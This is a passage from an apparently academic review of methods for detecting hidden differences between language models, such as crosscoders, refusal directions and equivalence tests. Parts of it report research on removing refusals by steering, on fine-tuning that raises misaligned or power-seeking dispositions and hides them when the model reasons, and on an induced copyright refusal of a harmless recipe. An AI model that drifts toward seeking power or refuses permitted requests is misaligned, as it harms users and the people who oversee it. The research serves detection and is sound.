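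Here aⱼ is feature j's direction after fine-tuning, and bⱼ is its direction before. The sum leaves out the 20% of features reserved for shared concepts, so the other features have to account for the difference. The training data also includes both models' responses to the same general prompts, which makes the effects of tuning easier to see.

Delta-Crosscoder found a feature that affected the trained behaviour in all ten narrowly tuned models tested, while earlier crosscoders did so in four to six. Kassem and colleagues also ran it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a valuable control for a tool designed to look for small changes. Every non-shared feature had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal use by both copies, so the method produced no false difference.

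Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, but they come from the same families that are easy to analyze with the Activation Difference Lens, and the lens did about as well on most of them. The results therefore don't show that Delta-Crosscoder would find the effects of broad post-training.

Kassem and colleagues also added the features' directions to the original models, before narrow tuning. One of these models correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed once they added the direction from a model trained on that claim. They treat such results as signs of a latent capability in the original models. This is plausible for misaligned behaviour, since the original model's training data surely included descriptions of bad behaviour. It is less convincing for an invented fact, because the direction comes from a comparison with a model trained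 on that fact and may itself carry some of the information.

### Models from different developers

Two unrelated models can differ in their tokenizers, layers and activation vector lengths, which rules out simply subtracting their activations. A crosscoder can still compare them because it has separate encoder and decoder weights for each model. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) matched tokens that cover the same text, reserved some features for each model, and had both models share the rest.

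Researchers comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made Qwen produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it made Qwen give a more truthful answer instead of its usual refusal. A Llama feature controlled claims of American superiority. The researchers also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model and unexpectedly found a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening it made GPT-OSS-20B refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds.

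Most of the features reserved for one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The features also varied between training runs of the crosscoder. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, the American one in four, and some narrower political features in only two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to suggest differences that other tests can check. They add that a feature exclusive to one model shows only a difference in representation, so Llama may well know about the Party's positions without having a matching direction for agreeing with them.

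Reserving features for each model can also cause problems when the models are closely related. In preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", where features assigned to one model resemble those assigned to the other.

### Explaining a leaderboard gap

These tools can be used to explain why one model outranks another. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's Gemma-2-9b-it with a version given further preference training by a method called SimPO. On LMArena, where people vote between anonymous answers, the SimPO version led by 20 Elo points, which means winning about 53% of votes. Correcting for style reduced the overall lead to 15 points and turned a 10-point lead in maths into a 12-point deficit.

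A BatchTopK crosscoder trained on the two models found no feature unique to either. Boughorbel and colleagues then compared each model with their shared base model, used Claude 3 Opus to label the features unique to each tuned version, and counted the labels. They report large changes in each category's share of the total. The published shares imply these counts:

| Category | Gemma-2-9b-it | SimPO version | Reported change in share |
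|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| Model self-reference | 9 | 4 | −44.1% |
| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% |

Boughorbel and colleagues conclude that SimPO greatly strengthens instruction following and weakens hallucination detection. Two more features for instruction following and three fewer for hallucination detection can't support that conclusion. The counts also come from two separately trained crosscoders, and retraining them on the same models might give different counts.

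Even reliable feature counts might not measure ability well. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that feature counts poorly predicted whether adding a direction could change which tool a model used. The smallest base model, with 270 million weights, had more tool-specific features than its instruction-tuned version, but steering the base model was ineffective.

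The direct comparison is more informative. It suggests that SimPO mostly changed how the model uses concepts it already had, though a crosscoder at one layer could have missed small changes.

### Refusal before chat tuning

Some released base models already refuse harmful requests, a behaviour people often credit to chat tuning. Given 100 harmful requests, the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48% on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. The exact rates depend on the prompt.

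Tuning seems to have strengthened an existing refusal mechanism in two of these models, Qwen and Gemma. Subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones gives a "refusal direction". Removing this direction from the base models' activations almost eliminated refusals. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too, and each chat version's direction worked as well as its base model's own.

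Unlike with the other two models, removing the direction did not stop the LLaMA 1 base model from refusing. Many of its refusals were statements that it didn't understand or wasn't able to help. Its web data dates from before the release of ChatGPT, so copied chatbot refusals can't easily explain this behaviour. The other two models are newer and may have learned to refuse from chatbot refusals in their web data, or from instruction data in pretraining.

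These results seem to conflict with the chat-only refusal features that Minder and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B. Both findings could be right if the base model can already refuse and chat tuning adds more specific triggers for refusing. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, a 2026 conference paper, applies a similar idea to reasoning. It divides the difference between a base model and a reasoning model into directions that bring out particular kinds of reasoning in the base model and a classifier that determines when to use each direction.

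### From internal differences to behaviour and later training

In the most relevant comparison for models with similar scores, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same maths data with either SFT or RL (*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*). The SFT version scored 69.2 on MATH-500 and the RL version scored 71.4, but on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, they scored 30.1 and 76.1. The original model had scored 77.6 on CommonsenseQA, so SFT had caused a large loss that the maths score didn't show.

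Using a crosscoder covering all three models, Shi and colleagues found many features specific to the SFT version and far fewer specific to the RL version. This fits the difference in scores, but they used the penalty that can make weak shared features look exclusive to one model, so the contrast may be real but its size is uncertain.

Shi and colleagues also looked for features that cause RL's wider benefits, using questions that the RL version answered correctly and the original model didn't. Strengthening 16 such features in the original model corrected 24.4% of its wrong answers on the CommonsenseQA questions. But each question has five options, so a model that swapped its wrong answer for one of the other four at random would be right 25% of the time. They report similar effects on two benchmarks they hadn't used to choose the features, but changes of the same size in random directions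 would be a better control.

An internal difference is a hypothesis about behaviour until someone changes the feature involved and sees a specific effect. Jiralerspong and Bricken's steering tests come closest to this standard, because steering the political features had a strong effect in one model and almost none in the other.

These experiments provide even weaker evidence about later training, because they didn't give both models the same further training and compare the results. Shuttleworth and colleagues, by contrast, tested whether differences in weights predicted forgetting. Two models may have similar activations on ordinary text but respond very differently to a weight update, and a clear difference in features may have no effect on learning.

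Lee and colleagues' two student models would make a good test because their outputs nearly matched, but only one relearned Korean quickly. If a crosscoder found traces of Korean in that model before relearning, and removing them slowed the relearning, then comparing internals would have predicted a difference in later training that was barely visible in the outputs.

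## What the cases share and what a sound measurement needs

The research on hidden differences falls into nine cases, which vary most in how closely the models matched before the test. This table gives one study for each case:

| Study and subject | What matched, and how closely | Test | Latent property | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues, spread of answers | Model family, not scores | 200 calls for each target distribution | Disposition | Outputs |
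| Wu and colleagues, transferred changes | Weights, to within a few percent, not scores | Same training on each version, with the base model's change moved to the tuned one | Durability | Training |
| Sheikh, repeated solutions | Maths scores, within 1.8 points in every run | Later training on other material | Durability | Training |
| Kang and colleagues, SFT before RL | Starting model, not scores | Same RL | Plasticity | Training |
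| Springer and colleagues, pretraining checkpoints | Pretraining run, not scores | Same instruction tuning | Plasticity and durability | Training |
| Donoway and colleagues, information in bits | Nothing, though similar final losses help | Loss on each example just before training on it | Latent capability | Training |
| Lee, Foote and colleagues, relearning | Next-token probabilities, almost exactly | Relearning a withheld skill | Latent capability | Training |
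| Domingues and colleagues, narrow fine-tuning | Anti-human answers, all under 1%, not capability | Same 13 narrow datasets | Disposition | Training |
| Minder and colleagues, internals | Input text, not scores | Crosscoder on one layer | None directly | Weights |

All nine studies found differences that a single benchmark score would not have revealed. But only Sheikh and Lee, Foote and colleagues first made sure that the models' scores or outputs agreed, so theirs is the strongest evidence that two models can look alike and still differ.

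A reversal in scores is the next best evidence. Springer and colleagues' longest-trained checkpoint scored higher than an earlier one before instruction tuning but lower after it, so its higher starting score can't explain the later gap. The other studies show real differences between models, but an ordinary benchmark might have detected some of them too.

### Showing that two scores are equal

People often call two scores equal because the difference between them is not statistically significant. With few test items, that is the likely result even when the models do differ.

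Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the basic formulas. If a model answers each of n questions once and gets a share p of them right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and the standard error of the difference between two separately analysed models is √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

Suppose two models both score about 95% on 221 questions, the size of Sheikh's maths test. Each score has a standard error of 1.47 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of 2.07 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference extends 4.1 points (1.96 standard errors) either way. Even if the two scores are identical, one model's true accuracy could be four points higher than the other's.

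An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. The experimenter fixes a margin m, then tests the claim that model A is better by at least m and the claim that it is worse by at least m. The data reject both claims at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −m and +m. In the example, that interval extends 3.4 points on either side of the observed difference, so identical scores would pass with a margin of 5 points but fail with a margin of 3.

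A paired comparison is usually more precise. Both models answer the same questions, and the experimenter analyses the difference on each one. If the averages are equal and p_d is the share of questions that exactly one model gets right, the standard error of the difference is √(p_d / n). When p_d is 4% on the 221 questions, the 90% interval shrinks to 2.2 points either way, which fits within the 3-point margin.

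Drawing several answers per question also makes scores less noisy. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, drawing four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of a score. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under test. The standard error should also account for groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

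Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of questions an equivalence test needs. With one constant corrected, it is

n = ((1.645 + 1.282) · √p_d / m)²

This gives an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero. (Singh uses 0.842 instead of 1.282, which gives only about a 60% chance because the test can fail on either side. The 0.842 would be right if it could fail on only one.) With 4% disagreement, a 3-point margin needs 381 questions and a 2-point margin needs 857. If the models differ slightly, the test needs more questions.

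Singh applied such a test to 1,707 published comparisons between a model and a compressed copy of it, with a margin of 2 points. In the larger and older of two groups, 4.9% of the comparisons showed equivalence and 26.5% showed a detectable difference. Another 69.2% showed neither, because those tests were too small to settle the question.

Whether two models count as equivalent depends on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares model designs in pairs. With a margin of 0.02 in the loss, 5 of 10 pairs counted as equivalent, and with 0.03 all 10 did. The paper also includes a clearly better design to show that the test could detect a difference. The 90% interval for that design's advantage ran from 0.025 to 0.041, so even this design would have counted as equivalent under the paper's widest margin, 0.05.

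A difference can also be statistically detectable and still fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models' scores on Korean and English puzzles, reports detectable gaps of up to 4.8 points in four models but treats the scores as equivalent because its margin is 10 points.

A study can avoid arguments over the margin by reporting the smallest one the data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For the two models at 95%, that margin is 3.4 points without pairing, and readers can compare it with the hidden difference. A mismatch of 3 points can't explain Sheikh's 36-point extra loss, but it could easily explain a 2-point gap after instruction tuning.

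The same reasoning applies after further training. Sheikh fixed a 3-point margin for differences in loss. After one epoch with a new adapter, the interval for the drilled model's extra loss (−2.0 to 2.5) was within that margin, which is good evidence that any effect was small. After one epoch of training all the weights, the interval ran from −0.9 to 4.0. The extra loss was not significantly different from zero, but the interval extends past the margin, so the result is inconclusive.

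### Equal averages, different answers

In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those the two got different questions right. In the most extreme case, on a 198-question test, 34 answers changed from right to wrong and another 34 from wrong to right.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) named such changes "flips". It reports that compressed models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals in multi-turn conversation, even when their accuracy on other benchmarks was similar.

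An experimenter should therefore report the share of flips next to the difference in scores. When a model samples its answers, some flips happen by chance, so the experimenter should also run one model twice to get a baseline. A share well above that baseline shows that the models are less alike than their scores suggest, though it doesn't prove that they will respond differently to later training.

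### What counts as the same training

"The same further training" leaves several choices open, and each can reverse the result.

One choice is whether to use a single learning rate or the best rate for each model. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary LoRA with nine variants that earlier papers had presented as improvements. The best rates for two methods could differ tenfold, so at any single rate one of them might look much better. With each method at its best rate, all the methods performed within 1–2% of one another. Lee, Ko and colleagues also checked 64 earlier papers and found that 46 had used one fixed rate.

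Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, where they trained two small models to recognise unsafe prompts. Full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2 to 3 points at conventional learning rates. When they used the same search to choose each method's learning rate for one of the models, the two methods passed an equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance.

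Those studies compare training methods, but the problem also arises when comparing starting models. Checkpoints can differ in sharpness, and a sharper one tends to need a lower learning rate. When each of Springer and colleagues' small models was trained at its best learning rate, longer pretraining eventually worsened results on only two of the six new tasks.

Both comparisons are useful. A fixed rate shows what happens when someone applies one recipe to both models, and each model's best rate shows what it can achieve. To keep the search for the best rates fair, each model should get the same number of trials, scored on questions that are not in the final test.

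The choice of adapter also matters, since a new adapter protected Sheikh's drilled model for an epoch. A base model has no earlier adapter to continue training, so researchers comparing it with its instruction-tuned version should give each model a new adapter that covers the same layers in both.

No choice of template is neutral. A chat template favours the tuned model, which was trained on it, while plain text may disrupt the behaviour that model learned. The wording of the instruction can also matter. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, fine-tuned models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, then measured how much their scores varied across paraphrased instructions. Fine-tuning reduced that variation in Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights. In the 8-billion-weight model, the result depended on which instruction the training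 examples had used. The safest approach is to train both versions in both formats and check whether their ranking changes.

### Several amounts of training

An experiment that tests only one amount of training can miss an effect or exaggerate it. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varied the share of harmful answers from 0% to 100%, and measured how often the model declined offers of more resources or power than it needed. When the model reasoned before answering, this rate hardly changed until 90% of the training answers were harmful. Testing only a 75% share would have shown no effect, and testing only 100% would have shown a 12-point drop but not the threshold.

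Results also vary within a run. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) scored every saved checkpoint in 75 fine-tuning runs and found a median gap of 3.5 points between a run's best and worst checkpoints. Comparing one model's best checkpoint with another's last one could produce a difference of that size where no real one exists.

Choosing checkpoints by their accuracy on separate validation questions avoids that bias, but it didn't clearly help. In the main analysis of maths models, the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy beat the final one by 0.01 points on average, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.35. A simpler solution is to name the endpoint before training and publish the whole curve.

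### A control without the suspected cause

A good control shares everything with the model under test except the suspected cause. Lee, Foote and colleagues' randomly initialised student and Sheikh's fresh-solution model both met this standard, so their experiments could identify a cause.

Kaplan's comparison shows what can go wrong without such a control. The original Qwen model refused 87% of harmful requests. After training on harmful medical advice it refused 62%, which looks like a 25-point effect. But a model trained on correct answers to the same questions refused 79%, so only about 16 points of the drop could come from the harmful content. (This part of the test had just 35 questions, so both figures are rough.)

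Alderete and colleagues used a similar control for text length. Training LoRA models to write a one-sentence reason after each verdict raised their accuracy by 4 points. Training them to write an empty sentence of the same length did not, so the extra tokens alone can't explain the gain.

Released instruction-tuned models rarely come with a control like this. Their developers changed the data, the format and the amount of training at the same time. To test whether the instructions matter, an experimenter needs another copy of the base model trained on the same amount of ordinary text.

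### Ability, willingness and format

A model may fail a test because it can't do the task, because it doesn't try, or because the grader can't read its answer. Sheikh separated the first two causes by scoring models with and without a forced reasoning block.

Kaplan's results show why a model needs to be tested both with and without reasoning. With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers was almost as likely to decline extra resources as the model trained only on correct ones. With reasoning off, it declined them 30 points less often. It gave harmful answers to 2% of unseen medical questions with reasoning and 42% without it, so a safety test run only in the default mode, with reasoning on, would have missed the change in its underlying disposition.

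The grader can matter even more. Singh rescored one model's existing GSM8K answers with a different rule for finding the final number, and accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

The scoring method can change the result even when almost every answer is readable. On a shopping-search task, Choi's Qwen3-8B model gave a valid label more than 99.8% of the time. Fine-tuning seemed to make the model more sensitive to the wording of the instruction when it wrote its answers freely, but this effect did not appear when Choi compared the probabilities of the two labels, though average accuracy was similar. An experimenter should therefore score both models in more than one way, and treat a difference that appears under only one method as a possible difference in format.

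### Repeating the training

The intervals described so far mostly cover uncertainty from the choice of test questions. They don't cover how much results would vary if the model were trained again with a different data order or adapter initialisation. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, changing only the random seed between two training runs of the same design changed the loss by 0.013, and the interval for that difference excluded zero.

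This limits some of the rankings in the nine cases. Domingues and colleagues trained each model once on each dataset, so their narrow intervals don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs. Sheikh repeated the main experiment and found an effect in the same direction each time, but the extra loss in one stress test varied almost fivefold.

Alderete and colleagues ran up to 15 seeds for each condition. They cite a simulation in which comparisons with one run per method found a false improvement about one time in ten and missed three out of four real ones.

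Fewer runs can still be useful if the experimenter treats each run as one observation, but adding test questions can't make up for having too few runs. Suppose both models train with the same set of seeds, and the difference between them varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 3 points. The 90% interval for the average difference extends 5.1 points either way with three seeds, 2.9 with five and 1.7 with ten.

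### Trying the method on a known difference

Before using a method to look for unknown differences, an experimenter should check that it finds none when the model hasn't changed and that it detects a change made on purpose.

Kaplan did both checks. For the first, each of 40 model versions answered every question twice. On the questions about resources and power, the two sets of answers differed significantly for 2 of the 40, the number expected by chance at the 5% level. The second check was the series of harmful shares.

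Kaplan also reports the smallest change that each comparison would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. It was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, but 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama 3.1 8B. Finding no change is therefore stronger evidence in the first case than in the other two. Readings of the unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so models being compared should run on the same server.

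### A design for one base model and its tuned version

A small laboratory could apply these requirements to test whether instruction tuning changes how well a model learns a new procedure. The following design uses OLMo-2 7B because its developers released a checkpoint for each training stage. It compares the base model with the SFT checkpoint to exclude the effects of later preference training and RL.

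To check that the two models are matched, the laboratory has both solve 2,000 generated multiplication problems in base 10, with the same worked examples in the prompt. It uses separate problems to choose a number of digits that gives similar scores, well away from 0% and 100%. The models count as matched only if the 90% paired interval for the difference in their scores lies within 3 points of zero. By the corrected formula, two equally good models have an 80% chance of passing even if they disagree on 21% of the problems. If the models fail, the laboratory can still run the experiment but must not call them matched.

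**Training.** The new task is multiplication in base 7, with written steps. Each run makes one pass through 6,400 examples in batches of 32, using a new LoRA adapter of the same rank on the same layers. The learning rate stays constant, so the laboratory can get a whole curve from one run by saving checkpoints after 160, 320, 640, 1,600, 3,200 and 6,400 examples. The first-pass losses needed for Donoway and colleagues' measure are in the training log.

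The third model is a control: a copy of the base model trained on ordinary text, with the same number of tokens and the same learning rate as the SFT stage. Training it is probably the most expensive step. As a control on the method itself, the laboratory also gives other copies of the base model a head start of 160 or 640 examples of the new task. Their curves should be ahead of the base model's by a known amount.

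The runs add up as follows:

| Purpose | Runs |
|---|---|
| Finding the best of five learning rates for each of three models | 15 |
| Best rates, in plain text and a chat template, with five seeds | 30 |
| One shared rate, in plain text, with five seeds | 15 |
| Two sizes of head start, with five seeds | 10 |
| Total | 70 |

If a worked solution averages 500 tokens, each run trains on 3.2 million tokens, and the 70 runs together train on 224 million. For comparison, Sheikh's much larger set of experiments cost about $2,600 in computing at list prices.

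At every checkpoint, the models solve the same 2,000 unseen base-7 problems twice, once responding freely and once continuing from a supplied opening of a worked solution. The laboratory decides in advance that the main result will be the difference in score averaged over the six checkpoints, with a margin of 5 points. Retesting the models on base-10 problems would also show how durable their matched skill was.

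A hidden difference in plasticity would be the best explanation if the 90% interval for the gap across seeds lay entirely beyond 5 points in the same direction for both templates, both scoring methods and both choices of learning rate. If the copy trained on ordinary text also behaved like the base model, the instruction data would be the likely cause. A gap that appeared only at the shared rate would mean that the models need different learning rates. A gap that appeared only in free responses would suggest a difference in format or willingness to answer.

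The result would be evidence against a hidden difference if all those intervals lay within 5 points of zero and the same test clearly detected the 640-example head start. That conclusion would apply to this pair, this task and differences of at least 5 points. If the test missed the head start or the intervals crossed the 5-point margin, the experiment would be inconclusive and the laboratory would need more seeds.
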